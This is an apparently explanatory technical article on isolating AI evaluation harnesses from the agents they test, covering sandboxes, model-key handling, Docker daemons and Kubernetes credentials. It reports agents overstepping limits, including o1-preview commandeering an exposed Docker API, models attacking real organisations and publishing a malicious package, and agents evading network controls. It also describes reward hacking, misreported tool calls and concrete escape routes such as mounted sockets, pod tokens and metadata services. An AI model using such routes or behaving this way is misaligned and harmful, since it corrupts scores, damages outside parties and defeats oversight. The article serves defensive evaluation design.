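# Separating the control plane from the agent plane in evaluation harnesses

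## What an evaluation harness is made of, and which parts the agent should not command

An evaluation harness is software that sets up a task for an AI agent, runs the agent on it, scores the result and records the run. An agent here is a language model that can use tools. It runs shell commands, edits files, queries databases or clicks through web pages, reads the output, and continues until it finishes or uses up its budget. AI companies, government institutes and university groups run harnesses because scores on sets of tasks are the main way to compare agents.

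A harness needs the power to start and delete containers, wipe a database, read the reference answers and write the score. The agent also needs some power to do its task, and it often works on the same machine or network. The control plane is the set of interfaces and credentials the evaluator uses to create, change, score, record or stop a run. The agent plane is everything the evaluator intends the agent to use for the task. Separating them means arranging the software so that nothing the agent does with its own tools can act as a command from the evaluator. Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues (2026), in *Who Grades the Agent?*, call the problem "adversarial measurement", in which the thing being measured can tamper with the instrument.

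### One run, from start to finish

In an invented task, a small web shop pays out wrong refunds, and the agent has to find and fix the bug in the shop's code. The shop's orders are stored in a test database, and everything runs on one server.

The harness first builds the environment. It calls the container daemon, a background program that starts, stops and inspects containers, to create a fresh container with the shop's code inside. This is the sandbox, the isolated container or virtual machine where the agent's commands run. Inspect, the open-source framework of the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), gives each task instance its own sandbox. It copies in the task's files and then runs a setup script, as UK AISI's *Sandboxing* describes. Some tasks add a target, a separate system for the agent to work on, such as a second container running a vulnerable server. Only the evaluator should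 be able to create or rebuild any part of this environment.

Then the harness starts the agent loop, the program that sends the model its context, receives its tool calls and returns the results. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls this program an "agent harness" or "scaffold", and the first term is easy to confuse with "evaluation harness". The evaluator should set the loop's limits and be able to stop it, while the model should only send requests.

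Suppose the agent calls a tool to see the refund code. In Inspect, the tool's own code runs in the framework's main process, outside the sandbox, and only the shell command that the tool requests runs inside. UK AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* gives a security reason for this design, which is that commands come from outside, so Inspect initiates everything that happens in the sandbox. Inside the sandbox, the agent should control the shell, the shop's code and ordinary database queries. An evaluator who restricts these too tightly ends up measuring the effect of the restrictions. The interface for adding new kinds of sandbox to Inspect has a similar division. UK AISI's *Sandboxes* lists the methods that run processes and handle files inside an environment separately from the methods that manage the environment's life cycle.

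When the agent stops, the harness collects the result, which may be an artifact (a file the agent leaves for the scorer) or the state of some system. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent may say it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. The agent should control what it submits, but not what else the harness collects.

The scorer, also called a grader or verifier, is the code or model that decides whether the agent did the task. Here it runs the shop's tests and compares the refunds with the expected amounts. Only the evaluator should command it, and the agent should affect it only through the submitted work. The harness then stores the score and transcript in a log, which the agent should not be able to edit. Teardown is the last step. Inspect removes the containers and networks automatically unless the evaluator asks it to keep them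 running for debugging.

*BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) formalizes much the same sequence: setup or reset, agent phase, handoff, computation of the outcome, collection of the reward, and release of logs and feedback. It sorts resources by who controls them and treats a run as compromised when, for example, the agent sees or modifies protected state, or undeclared material gets into the scoring. The order of events matters in this model because the scorer may read something the agent changed much earlier, in which case even a correct scorer can return a wrong result.

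### Planes, telephone tones and isolation

"Control plane" is a networking term. In a router, the control plane computes the routing table and the data plane uses it to forward packets. Cluster software such as Kubernetes, which runs containers across many machines, adopted the term for the components that determine what runs where, as distinct from the machines that run the workload. The analogy to agent evaluation is a bit loose, because an agent, unlike a packet, may try to alter the system that controls it.

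The North American long-distance telephone network once set up calls with audible tones sent on the same line as the caller's voice. The switches responded to the tones regardless of who produced them. In the 1960s, a small community of hobbyists built "blue boxes" that generated the tones, and used them to place calls that the phone company billed to another number or failed to bill at all. Phone companies later moved the control signals onto separate digital channels. An admin interface, one meant for a tool's operator or developer, has the same weakness as the old switches if it sits on the agent's network and accepts any well-formed request.

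Evaluators mostly use the word "isolation" for separating the control plane from the agent plane. UK AISI's protocol grades isolation along three axes: tooling (which tools the model has, and whether it can execute code), host (whether it could escape to the underlying machine) and network. The Hawk platform from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has two isolation levels, "standard" and "strict". According to METR's *Isolation Levels*, even a strict sandbox with full internet access cannot reach the Kubernetes API of the cluster it runs on, which keeps the control plane separate from the agent.

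The two vocabularies differ in places. Isolation describes the boundary around a sandbox, and it helps less when the dangerous capability is inside the sandbox, such as a reset function in a database the task needs. METR makes a related point in its documentation, which says that isolation limits where the agent can go but not what it does there.

### Three questions about an interface

For any interface in a harness, it helps to ask:

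- Can the agent reach it?
- What authority does it grant?
- Does it exist while the agent is running?

The web shop's test database has a reset endpoint, an address where the harness can send a request to restore the original orders.

| Interface | Can the agent reach it? | What authority does it grant? | Does it exist while the agent is running? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Container daemon | Only if a connection to it is open from the sandbox | Starting, changing and reading any container on the server, which can amount to control of the server | Yes, the harness uses it to run tool calls |
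| Reset endpoint of the test database | Yes, if the shop's own database login also works there | Wiping the orders and reloading the originals | Yes, unless the harness switches it off after setup |
| Scorer and expected refunds | Only if they sit in the sandbox or on a path open to it | Determining the score | It need not, since the harness can bring them in afterwards |

The daemon must keep running during the run, so it is safe only if the agent can't reach it. Inspect by default blocks sandboxes from writing to folders on the host, but UK AISI warns that this check covers only shared folders. An agent can still get access to the host through a Docker socket, the local connection point to the daemon of Docker, a common container system.

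The shop does need the database, so the evaluator cannot cut the agent off from it and has to limit the agent's authority instead, for instance by giving the shop a login without reset rights. Even a reset matters if the scorer reads refund totals from that database, because an agent that restores the original orders changes the evidence. The agent may do this only to clean up data that its own testing altered.

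Much of the scorer's protection comes from timing. The harness of *Tencent WorkBuddy Bench* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, introduces its grading material only after the agent has finished acting, which keeps the answers out of the agent's sight. This protection is incomplete because the agent's code can still run after the agent stops. Houlamy and colleagues assume an attacker that keeps acting through such code, so the harness has to treat the agent as still running when the scorer executes any program the agent left behind.

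An interface that fails all three questions gives the agent an opportunity to take a shortcut, but the agent may not use it. Zheng and colleagues keep exposure and use strictly apart, and one task shows why they are right to do so. The agent had to group records belonging to the same customer, and the correct grouping was available on the public internet. In one run the agent worked out the grouping from the records, while in another it downloaded the answers. The task was faulty in both runs, but the agent took the shortcut in only one. Both runs got the same reward, so no one could have told from the score which one it was.

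### Why test tools come with so much power

Agents behave differently from one attempt to the next, so evaluators run each task many times. Anthropic's July 2026 review of its cybersecurity evaluations covered 141,006 runs. At that scale, rebuilding a database by hand between runs is impractical, but a reset endpoint can do it quickly.

Resets also make results comparable. If the second agent starts with the first agent's half-repaired shop, the difference between their scores means very little. Evaluators therefore value tools that can force a system into an exact known state, whatever happened before. Developers of ordinary software want the same power for their own tests, but the programs they test don't normally explore their environment. Much of the trouble probably comes from using such tools, with their defaults unchanged, to evaluate agents that do.

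### Use without hostile intent

Reward hacking means obtaining a high score by a route the task designer did not intend, whatever the model's motive. The term comes from reinforcement learning, a training method in which a model can learn any behavior that earns the reward, including behavior the designer did not want. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, likewise holds that the validity of an evaluation depends on whether the solution violated the evaluator's intent, and it treats the model's understanding of the rules as a separate issue.

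An agent can reach the harness's controls just by exploring. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) studies agents that come across a parser, a metadata file or a benchmark script while doing a task, under a system prompt that does not mention evaluation. An agent trying to make the shop's tests pass may treat a reset endpoint as an ordinary feature of the database.

Broken tasks make this more likely. Anthropic advises that when an agent never passes a task in many trials, the task is usually at fault. The agent does not detect the fault and keeps trying things. In a 2024 case described in OpenAI's *o1 system card*, a model whose target had failed to start turned to the container daemon instead, behaviour that OpenAI called benign. UK AISI found a similar pressure in July 2026, when agents in a cyber test took unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. According to UK AISI's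 *Incident Report*, faulty prompts had led some agents to conclude that no solution existed within the rules. But faulty prompts can't be the whole explanation, because agents in other runs behaved the same way with correct instructions.

Anthropic has changed its position on how reassuring the absence of hostile intent should be. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes Claude models that broke into real organisations' systems after being wrongly told they were in a simulation without internet access. Anthropic initially judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, but it withdrew much of that judgment in September. Its researchers had replayed parts of the run by one model, Claude Mythos 5, with clearer evidence that the internet was real. The model mostly kept attacking and stopped only when the evidence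 was unambiguous. Anthropic now speaks of biased reasoning and recklessness, though it still found no sign of goals beyond the assigned task.

An agent with no goals of its own can still do serious harm while pursuing the evaluator's goal. It is safer for harness designers to assume that an agent will eventually try whatever it can reach.

It is hard to say how often this happens. CAISI searched its old evaluation logs and found that successful cheating was relatively rare on most of its benchmarks and that failed attempts were much more common. Zheng and colleagues found reward hacking in 314 of 456 runs (69%), but they selected those runs from more than 31,000 and included some in which people had deliberately elicited the behaviour. The 69% is therefore not a base rate, though the runs are useful for studying how agents hack rewards.

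### False scores and outside damage

One harm is a false score. CVE-Bench tasks require agents to exploit a particular known vulnerability, but CAISI caught GPT-4o knocking its target offline with a flood of data instead. The scorer checked whether the server had stopped responding, so it awarded the point. This made the score inaccurate and could put models that did the task as intended at a disadvantage in the comparison, though it harmed no one outside the evaluation.

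The other harm is damage outside the test. One of the Claude models in the July report published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it in roughly an hour. In the UK AISI case, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. The worst was an attempt to add malicious code to an open-source project, using invented people to argue for it. A human maintainer rejected the code, and UK AISI has found no resulting real-world harm.

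Neither of those cases needed an admin interface. The agents had an open internet connection, by mistake in Anthropic's tests and by design in UK AISI's, so perfectly separating the reset endpoints and scorers from the agents would have changed nothing. Outside damage depends mainly on where the agent plane ends. The same gap can still lead to both harms. In July 2026, models under test at OpenAI got past their network controls and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face while looking for material related to their tasks.

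With an intact log, an evaluator can find a false score months later and strike it out, which is one reason the log belongs on the control plane. An evaluator can also find an intrusion in the logs, but cannot undo it. In August 2026, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from a January run, in transcripts that its first search had missed.

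## Where the agent loop, its tools and the model credentials run

Most agents depend on a model that runs on a company's servers. The harness calls it with an API key, a secret string that identifies the account to charge. Anyone who has the key can make calls on that account, and calls that bypass the harness don't appear in its log. The evaluator therefore wants to keep the key out of the agent's reach, even though the agent needs the model for every step.

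The two main arrangements are to run the agent loop outside the sandbox and send commands in, or to install a complete agent program inside the sandbox and give it a route out to the model. The choice affects where the prompts and logs are kept and how much the evaluator can trust the logs.

### The loop outside the sandbox

UK AISI open-sourced Inspect in May 2024, and Inspect's own agents keep the loop outside. Suppose the agent repairing the web shop wants to search the code for the word "refund":

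1. Inspect's main process sends the model the conversation so far and a description of the available tools, using the API key.
2. The model replies with a tool call, which names the shell tool and gives the search as its argument.
3. Inspect runs the tool's code in the main process, and that code asks the sandbox to execute the search.
4. The sandbox provider, a plug-in for one particular kind of sandbox, passes the request to the container, where the search runs.
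5. The output returns to the main process, which logs it and adds it to the conversation for the next model call.

The key, the conversation and the log all stay outside the container. An agent with full control of the container therefore cannot change the record of which commands it ran, though it can affect what those commands return.

This separation depends on how each tool was written. As UK AISI points out, adding a sandbox to a task does not move tools, agents or scorers into it, so a custom tool that opens files directly will open them on the evaluator's machine. Inspect's default Docker configuration gives the container no network access, but a web search tool, which runs outside the container, can still reach the internet. A custom configuration replaces that default, and the container then has internet access unless the new file turns it off.

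Inspect includes support for Docker. Separate packages add support for Kubernetes clusters, virtual machines under Proxmox or Vagrant, and cloud services such as Modal and Daytona. Tools call the same methods with every provider, so an evaluator can replace containers with virtual machines without rewriting the agent.

One built-in option, called "local", has the interface of a sandbox but doesn't isolate the agent. It runs the agent's commands in the evaluation's own file system as the same user, so the agent can read whatever that user can, which may well include the logs, the reference answers and a file of API keys. UK AISI says to use this option only when the evaluation already runs inside another sandbox. That outer sandbox protects the rest of the machine but still leaves the evaluation exposed to the agent.

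### Grading isolation by tooling, host and network

UK AISI released the Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit in August 2025, after finding that existing sandboxes required trade-offs. Some, for example, could run Python securely but blocked the internet or the file system. The toolkit has three plug-ins: Docker Compose for groups of containers, Kubernetes for larger environments, and Proxmox for high-risk evaluations that need virtual machines. UK AISI also helped CAISI, METR and Apollo Research, another AI evaluation organisation, adopt these plug-ins.

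The accompanying protocol grades tooling, host and network isolation separately because each restricts something different. A model whose only tool is a calculator needs little host isolation, since it can't execute code. The web shop agent has a shell, so the host boundary matters, but the agent can work without any network. An agent being tested for sandbox escape needs a much stronger host boundary. A virtual machine with open internet access has strong host isolation but almost no network isolation. Stronger host isolation would not have protected the organisations that Claude models broke into.

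UK AISI leaves the choice to the senior owner and technical lead of each evaluation. When it released the toolkit, it was mainly concerned about agents accidentally damaging infrastructure, though it was also running more tests in which agents deliberately tried to escape.

The three grades don't fully describe a harness, because two evaluations with the same tools, containers and network rules can still differ in whether the model key is inside the sandbox.

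### A complete agent inside the sandbox

Evaluators often want to test a commercial coding agent, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex CLI. These programs have their own loop and tools, and they are designed to run on the computer they are working on. Harbor, a framework from the team behind the Terminal-Bench benchmark, supports running the agent loop either inside or outside the container. According to Harbor's *Core Concepts*, most of its agents are "installed" in the container, which lets them bring their custom tools.

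An installed agent needs a way to call the model. The simplest way is to put the provider's key in the agent's environment variables and open a network connection. One example in Harbor's documentation passes an OpenAI key to the agent this way. The commands the agent runs can usually read the key too. The agent could use it to consult another model, and the harness would have no record of the conversation.

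Inspect has a "sandbox bridge" that avoids this, which UK AISI's *Agent Bridge* describes in detail. With the bridge, the search for "refund" goes like this:

1. The agent program builds the prompt inside the sandbox and sends it to what it treats as the model company's address.
2. A small proxy in the sandbox receives the request and relays it to Inspect's main process outside.
3. Inspect calls the model with its own key, logs the request and the reply, and sends the reply back in.
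4. The agent program finds the tool call in the reply and runs the search itself, as an ordinary process in the sandbox.
5. The program includes the search results in its next request, which is the first Inspect sees of them.

| | Loop outside | Agent and key inside | Agent inside, using the bridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model key | Outside | Inside | Outside |
| Prompts and conversation | Outside | Inside | Inside, with each request logged outside |
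| What runs the shell command | The harness | The agent program | The agent program |
| Record of tool calls | The harness's own | The agent program's | The agent program's, as it appears in the logged requests |

The last row describes the bridge's main weakness. Inspect itself records the model calls, but it doesn't run or check the commands inside the sandbox, and the agent can misreport them. UK AISI recommends using one of Inspect's own agents when the evaluator needs a reliable record of tool calls. Harbor's logs of installed agents have a similar weakness, because Harbor typically builds the logs after the run from files the agent program wrote.

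By default, any process in the sandbox can call the bridge, and Inspect can't distinguish the agent program's calls from those of a script the agent started. An agent that gains root (administrator) access in its container can also alter the model's replies before they reach the agent program. UK AISI advises evaluators not to rely on a non-root account to prevent this, because a capable model may gain root access anyway.

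### What can pass through a model connection

A request to a model can also use tools such as web search and code execution, which run on the model company's servers, where the sandbox's network rules don't apply. METR tells evaluators to treat enabling such a tool as granting network access. The bridge withholds these tools unless the evaluator enables them. It also rejects images given as web addresses, because something outside the sandbox would have to fetch them. But most ready-made agents in Inspect SWE, a package from Meridian Labs, enable web search by default, so an agent in a container with no network may still search the web.

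The bridge also restricts which models the agent can call. If the agent program requests a model the evaluator has not set up, the request goes to the model under test. UK AISI warns against giving the agent a model name that routes to the grader or monitor.

An evaluator may want some tools to run outside the sandbox, for example to query a database on the host, as Meridian Labs' *Claude Code* describes. The bridge runs such a tool only when the model has proposed a call with the same arguments, and only once per proposal. This stops a script in the sandbox from making calls that the model hasn't proposed. The rule doesn't work for Codex CLI with most current GPT models, because the model writes a program that calls the tools, and the bridge receives a proposal only for the program. The evaluator has to switch the rule off for those tools, and then a script can call them any number of times.

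UK AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?* shows how much a model connection can reveal. Researchers put OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox whose only outside connection was through internal model proxies, and prompted it to learn what it could about its deployment. From its own configuration files, the agent worked out how the institute routed and authenticated model calls. One API call returned the names of more than a thousand fine-tuned models, which the agent used to reconstruct a timeline of the institute's research. The researchers then added another proxy layer that showed the agent only dummy keys and addresses. The agent got around it and identified the institute again from the security certificates of other services.

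The researchers had asked the agent to explore, so the experiment is evidence of what an agent can find, not what it would look for unprompted. But it suggests that hiding the real key is not enough. The list of models was not useful for any task, and a proxy that accepted only the calls the agent needed would not have returned it.

### Hawk's trusted runner

METR's Hawk runs Inspect evaluations on a Kubernetes cluster. According to METR's *Architecture*, a researcher submits a configuration file, and Hawk's server starts a runner, which is a container for Inspect's main process. The runner then creates the sandboxes as separate containers. METR's *Sandbox Network Isolation* places the trust boundary between the runner and the sandboxes. The trusted runner makes every model call, and the untrusted sandboxes have neither a model key nor the address of the service that reaches the models.

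The runner normally has no provider key either. It sends its model calls to a proxy called Middleman, which holds the keys for OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies. The runner presents a short-lived token, and Middleman checks that the token's owner may use the requested model before forwarding the call with the real key. Hawk rejects any evaluation configuration that sets an API key directly. According to METR's *LLM Proxy (Middleman)*, administrators can edit the address Middleman uses for a provider, so Middleman sends each key only to hosts that the deployment's configuration allows for that key. Researchers can bypass Middleman by using their own key, which is then in the runner but not in the sandbox.

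Middleman is one of several security layers. According to METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026), staff reach the internal network through a VPN with single sign-on, and researchers can view transcripts only from models they have permission to use.

An expiring token is safer to lose than a permanent provider key, but it can still grant broad access. In a run with ordinary user credentials, the runner holds the token of the researcher who launched it. According to METR's *Security*, the task's code, which executes in the runner, can then do whatever that researcher can. If the researcher is an administrator, this includes resuming other people's runs and making destructive edits to their results. METR recommends separate accounts for administrative work and also offers restricted credentials, which give the run its own token. A person wrote the task code, so the agent doesn't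 get these powers directly, but an agent that managed to execute code in the runner would gain much more than access to a model.

To write logs to cloud storage, the runner exchanges its token for temporary credentials that work only on the current evaluation's folder. Hawk can also require a second token that proves which job is making the request, so that one run can't get credentials for another's logs. This requirement is off by default. When it's off, a missing or mismatched second token triggers a warning, but Hawk may still issue the credentials if the user's own permissions are broad enough.

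### Domain allowlists and offline scorers

A Hawk sandbox starts with access only to the cluster's name service and the other containers of the same task attempt. At the strict level, the evaluator lists the web hosts the sandbox may reach, and the task cannot add to the list. On deployments with hardened sandboxes, a proxy outside the sandbox enforces the list. For an ordinary listed host, the proxy allows requests that fetch data and blocks uploads. An exception lets the agent copy code from GitHub but not push changes to it. METR notes that the agent can still send data out in the address or headers of a permitted request.

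Some tasks need a login, for instance to a private code repository. The proxy can add the credential after the request leaves the sandbox, so the agent can use the login without holding the credential. The evaluator still has to choose carefully which requests to permit, because the agent can do anything with the login that those requests allow.

Hawk can also take a single container offline with the setting `network_mode: none`, which blocks its access to the internet, DNS and neighbouring containers. METR recommends this setting for a scorer or hidden test set that shares a sandbox with the agent. The harness can still run commands in the container and move files to it through the Kubernetes API, which the agent cannot reach.

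### Helper programs and the replies they send

Some frameworks put a helper program in the sandbox to run commands there. Inspect copies its own binaries into the sandbox for certain tools. One is a server that starts processes at Inspect's request. It has to run as root for Inspect to choose which user each command runs as. When the sandbox is a small virtual machine, Hawk installs these tools before the task's own container starts.

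Hawk has another helper, execd, for Amazon's Nitro Sandboxes, one of the kinds of virtual machine Hawk supports. In a sandbox with a network card, execd receives commands and files from the runner over an encrypted connection, and a network rule blocks all other connections to execd, including those from the sandbox's own containers. When the runner starts execd, execd prints a fingerprint of its certificate, and the runner accepts only a connection with that certificate. The runner proves its own identity with a new key it generates for each start.

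These measures protect the channel but can't guarantee that a reply is true. METR acknowledges that a root process in the sandbox can stop execd or impersonate it, though only for that sandbox. The harness can reasonably trust that a reply came from a particular sandbox, but it should treat the contents, such as command output, exit codes and files, as data the agent may have written.

A sandbox's replies can mislead even without tampering. With Inspect's built-in providers, a command that prints more than 10 megabytes returns only the end of its output and still reports success, so code that reads the output may be using only part of it. A timeout can mean that the program ran too long, which many code benchmarks count as a wrong answer, or that the sandbox stopped responding. Inspect's Docker provider reports one kind of timeout when a timer inside the container ended the command and another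 when the provider's own wait outside the container expired, so a scorer can avoid counting a sandbox failure against the agent. The agent may control the machine that runs the first timer, so the label is better for sorting out ordinary faults than for detecting manipulation.

A helper may also have more permissions than the agent. If a harness reads a file on the agent's behalf without specifying a user, Inspect uses the sandbox's default account, which may be root. The agent could then receive a file that its own account cannot open. UK AISI tells developers to specify the agent's user for such reads and writes.

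In the worst case, a reply takes over the program reading it. In its 2025 announcement of the toolkit, UK AISI wrote that it was actively considering a scenario in which sandboxed agents might in future try to reach Inspect's Python code through injection attacks, where data gets treated as instructions or code. Keeping the loop outside the sandbox does not protect against such an attack, because the main process has to read the replies in either layout.

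### Realism, speed and compatibility

When the agent loop runs outside the container, the evaluator tests the model with tools the evaluator chose. Harbor's reference agent, Terminus-2, runs in a separate process and works through a single terminal session in the container. Evaluators can use this setup to compare different models under the same conditions, but few people use models that way. An agent installed in the container is closer to the product customers use.

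An agent program run through Inspect's bridge still differs slightly from the original product. By default, the bridge ignores the program's temperature and reasoning effort settings because they were meant for a different model. Claude Code normally sends some background work to a smaller model, but the bridge routes that work to the model under test unless the evaluator configures it otherwise. A score for "Claude Code" from such a harness therefore depends on the bridge's settings as well as on the program.

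Speed probably matters less in choosing between the layouts. Every command crosses the sandbox boundary when the loop runs outside it, and every model request does when the agent is installed inside. Inspect's sandbox services check for new requests every two seconds by default, which can add some delay for an installed agent. Harbor attributes most of the slowness of agent evaluations to the number of turns and the time each command takes. It addresses this by running many attempts in parallel, 32 at once in its example.

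Compatibility is the strongest argument for installing the agent. A commercial program with a built-in loop can't easily be split in two. Meridian Labs' *Inspect SWE* runs such programs with any model while keeping Inspect's token limits, time limits and transcripts. Inspect can also run agents written in Python inside its main process, which is convenient but gives their tools access to the evaluator's files and network. UK AISI says not to do this with a model that may try to bypass controls.

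An installed agent behind a bridge is a sensible choice for comparing commercial products, provided the evaluator checks which outside tools it grants. An outside loop is better for testing whether a model tampers with its own evaluation, even if the agent is less like a commercial product, because the main evidence in such a test is the record of what the agent did.

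## Container runtimes and cluster managers

The software that creates a sandbox can also control much else on the same machine. On a single server, this software is usually a container runtime such as Docker. Larger evaluation platforms add a cluster manager, typically Kubernetes, to run containers across many machines. An agent that can send commands to either one controls part of its own evaluation, no matter how secure its container is.

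### What a container runtime does

A container runtime starts with an image, a packaged file system that holds a program and everything it needs. It runs the program as ordinary Linux processes with a restricted view of the machine. According to Docker's security documentation, the restriction comes largely from two features of the Linux kernel. Namespaces give each container its own process list and network stack, so a process in one container can't see processes in another or on the host. Control groups limit how much memory, processor time and disk traffic a container can use. They stop a runaway container from bringing down the server, but they don't protect data.

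Docker also drops most of the root account's special powers, so root inside a container can do much less than root on the host. In the web shop example, these restrictions normally keep an agent with a shell away from the harness's files and processes. But programs in the container still make their requests, known as system calls, to the same kernel that the harness uses.

The Docker daemon, which creates and manages containers, runs as root by default. It takes instructions through an API, normally over a Unix socket, a special file whose permissions determine who can use it. Docker tells administrators to let only trusted users control the daemon, because it can share any host directory with a container without limiting what the container can do there. Anyone who can create containers can therefore read and change every file on the host without exploiting a bug, so patching Docker won't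 prevent this. On an evaluation server, those files may include the reference answers, the logs and the model keys.

In Docker's optional "rootless" mode, the daemon has only the rights of an ordinary user. This protects the rest of the server, but if the same user runs the harness, an agent that controls the daemon can still reach the harness's files.

The daemon's API can also listen on the network. Docker warns that even if a firewall blocks other machines, containers on the same host may still reach the API because they are already behind the firewall. Docker now requires encryption and certificates for a network API, and the daemon fails at startup if encryption is missing.

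### Why harnesses expose the daemon

Suppose the web shop task asks the agent to fix the refund bug, build a new image of the shop and start it next to a fresh database. Software developers routinely do this, so a test of coding agents can reasonably include it. The agent needs a container daemon for this, and the server already has one. Sharing the daemon's socket with the sandbox takes little configuration, but according to Docker's *Isolation layers*, it would give the agent full access to the user's environment.

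The evaluator could instead run a second daemon inside the agent's container (Docker-in-Docker). Docker's *Why MicroVMs* (2026) argues against this because the inner daemon needs elevated privileges that undermine the outer container's isolation. Docker was promoting a product that avoids the problem, but the objection is sound because the evaluator has to restore privileges that Docker normally removes.

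A harness that runs in a container has to reach the daemon to start the sandboxes, so evaluators commonly mount the daemon's socket in the harness's container. This is defensible as long as the agent's commands run somewhere else. It becomes dangerous when combined with an option like Inspect's "local" sandbox, which runs the agent's commands in the same container as the harness. That container hardly confines an agent that can reach the socket, though the evaluator may think of it as the sandbox.

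Speed is another reason. Docker argues that developers tend to skip isolation because general-purpose virtual machines start slowly and use a lot of resources. An evaluator with thousands of runs faces that delay and resource use on each one.

### The o1-preview case

A well-known case of an agent using a container daemon comes from OpenAI's (2024) tests of o1-preview, an early reasoning model, on capture-the-flag challenges. In these hacking exercises, the player has to recover a secret piece of text, the flag, from a vulnerable system. The version tested was a research model without the release candidates' additional safety training. In one challenge, the target was a container running vulnerable software, but a bug in the evaluation infrastructure prevented it from starting, which made the task impossible as designed.

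The model couldn't connect to its target, suspected a network fault and searched the network for it. It found the Docker daemon's API on the evaluation host, a virtual machine. A misconfigured container network had left the API open, which gave the model control over the host's containers. The model identified the broken container and briefly tried to work out why it wouldn't start. When that failed, it used the daemon to start a modified copy and obtained the flag without exploiting the challenge's intended vulnerability.

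OpenAI considered this benign and within the system administration and troubleshooting that it expects from models. It also saw "key elements of instrumental convergence and power seeking" in the episode. Instrumental convergence is the idea that agents with very different goals tend to seek the same things, such as resources, because these are useful for almost any goal. In OpenAI's reading, the model found its goal impossible, gathered more resources (access to the Docker host) and used them to reach the goal in an unexpected way.

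The troubleshooting explanation fits the model's actions up to the failed repair. It fits less well after that, because starting a modified copy to get the flag doesn't repair anything. But OpenAI's account gives no sign that the model wanted the access for anything beyond the challenge, so "power seeking" describes the pattern of its actions better than its motive.

OpenAI added that its infrastructure did not rely on Docker's isolation or on the virtual machine boundary for security, and that it remained secure despite the misconfiguration. It did not say which layer it relied on instead or describe a fix. The statement is reassuring about damage outside the test, but it doesn't settle whether the result was valid, because a scorer that checks only for the flag would credit the model with an exploit it never carried out.

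A model with modest hacking skill can use an open daemon, because doing so takes only ordinary knowledge of Docker. OpenAI rated this model's cybersecurity risk as low. The final release version, which roughly matched the research version, solved 7.3% of the professional-level challenges and none of the college-level ones, with 12 attempts at each. More capable models have since gone much further. After agents under test gained administrator rights over a Kubernetes cluster in July 2026, OpenAI began requiring virtual machines for high-risk code.

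### Is a container enough?

An evaluator can confine an agent by running it in a container. Docker considers its containers quite secure by default, especially if the programs inside don't run as root, and the kernel's namespace code has been running on production servers since 2008. But Docker also describes a primary risk, which is that a container's default capabilities and mounts may leave it incompletely isolated, either on their own or in combination with a kernel vulnerability.

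The o1-preview case exposed a different weakness. According to OpenAI, the model got a program on the host to act for it, without breaking out of a container. gVisor is an open-source tool for sandboxing containers. According to its *Security Model*, an attacker who can reach a vulnerable service or another API on the host doesn't need extra privileges inside the container. gVisor's developers warn that sandboxing can't replace a secure overall design.

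The agent may also be able to send requests to a neighbouring container that holds the hidden tests, even though it can't see that container's processes. Docker compares the containers on a host to physical machines connected to one Ethernet switch, which can exchange traffic unless someone restricts it.

Knowing that an agent runs in a container is not enough to tell whether it is adequately sandboxed. A container with no network, no shared folders and no daemon socket is a reasonable sandbox for a routine coding task with a model that the evaluator doesn't expect to attack the kernel. If the container also has access to the host's daemon socket, the agent can take over the server.

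### Kubernetes and its API

A Kubernetes cluster is a group of machines called nodes. Kubernetes places containers on nodes in units called pods, each of which holds one or more containers. Users and programs manage the cluster through the Kubernetes API, which lets them create and delete pods and read the passwords and keys that the cluster stores as "secrets".

A platform that creates a pod for each sandbox needs a credential with the right to create pods. Kubernetes' *Securing a Cluster* warns that this right can be unexpectedly powerful. Clusters have partitions called namespaces (unrelated to the kernel feature), some of which allow privileged pods with extensive access to the node. Such pods may be able to escape their containers and gain further rights. An account that isn't allowed to create pods directly can still get them if it can create a "deployment", because Kubernetes creates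 pods to carry out the deployment.

Besides the main API, a cluster can be controlled through its nodes and its database. Each node runs a kubelet, a program that manages the node's pods and has its own API. By default, this API accepts requests without authentication, which operators of production clusters should change, according to the Kubernetes documentation. The cluster keeps its state in a database called etcd, where write access is equivalent to root on the entire cluster. An evaluator who has secured the main API still needs to make sure that sandboxes can't reach the kubelets or etcd.

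### Service accounts and the metadata service

Some pods need to call the Kubernetes API themselves, so every pod has an identity called a service account. According to Kubernetes' *Service Accounts*, a pod without an assigned account gets the default account of its namespace, and Kubernetes puts a token for the account in the pod's file system unless configured not to. An agent with a shell in the pod may well be able to read the token.

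With Kubernetes' role-based access control on, the default account can do little more than discover what the API offers, so its token is not very useful to an agent. The token becomes dangerous if someone gives the default account more rights, perhaps because the harness's runner uses that account and needs to create sandboxes. Every pod in the namespace that uses the default account, including the sandboxes, then has the same rights.

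Since version 1.22, Kubernetes has given pods short-lived service account tokens and rotated them automatically. This helps if a token later appears in a published transcript, but it does little against an agent that is still running, because the pod keeps getting new tokens.

Cloud metadata services are another source of credentials. A cloud virtual machine can query a local metadata service for information about itself, and the response may include credentials for other cloud services. Google's version of Kubernetes uses this metadata to configure its nodes. Some of it is sensitive, and Google Cloud's *Protecting cluster metadata* advises shielding it from the cluster's workloads.

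By default, though, pods can query the service too, and the credentials they get belong to the node. Kubernetes warns that an attacker can use them to gain more rights in the cluster or to reach other services under the same cloud account. If the nodes can write to the storage that holds the evaluation logs, an agent with a node's credentials can too. Removing the service account token from the pod doesn't prevent this.

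Metadata can be revealing even when it contains no credentials. Google Cloud's *GKE Sandbox* recommends blocking workloads' access to metadata even when they have cloud identities of their own, because it can disclose the project's ID and the node's name and zone. An evaluator has an extra reason to do so, since the agent might infer from the project's ID that it is being tested.

### Defences, roughly from strongest to weakest

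The ranking is loose because the defences block different routes. A stronger kernel boundary, for example, does nothing about an open daemon.

The strongest defence is to give the agent no access to any daemon that controls something outside its sandbox. The sandbox then has neither the daemon's socket nor a network route to its API. The evaluator should check this from inside a container, because the firewall problem that Docker describes can make a test from another machine produce the wrong result. The agent and the harness still share a kernel, and the agent can't do tasks that involve building images.

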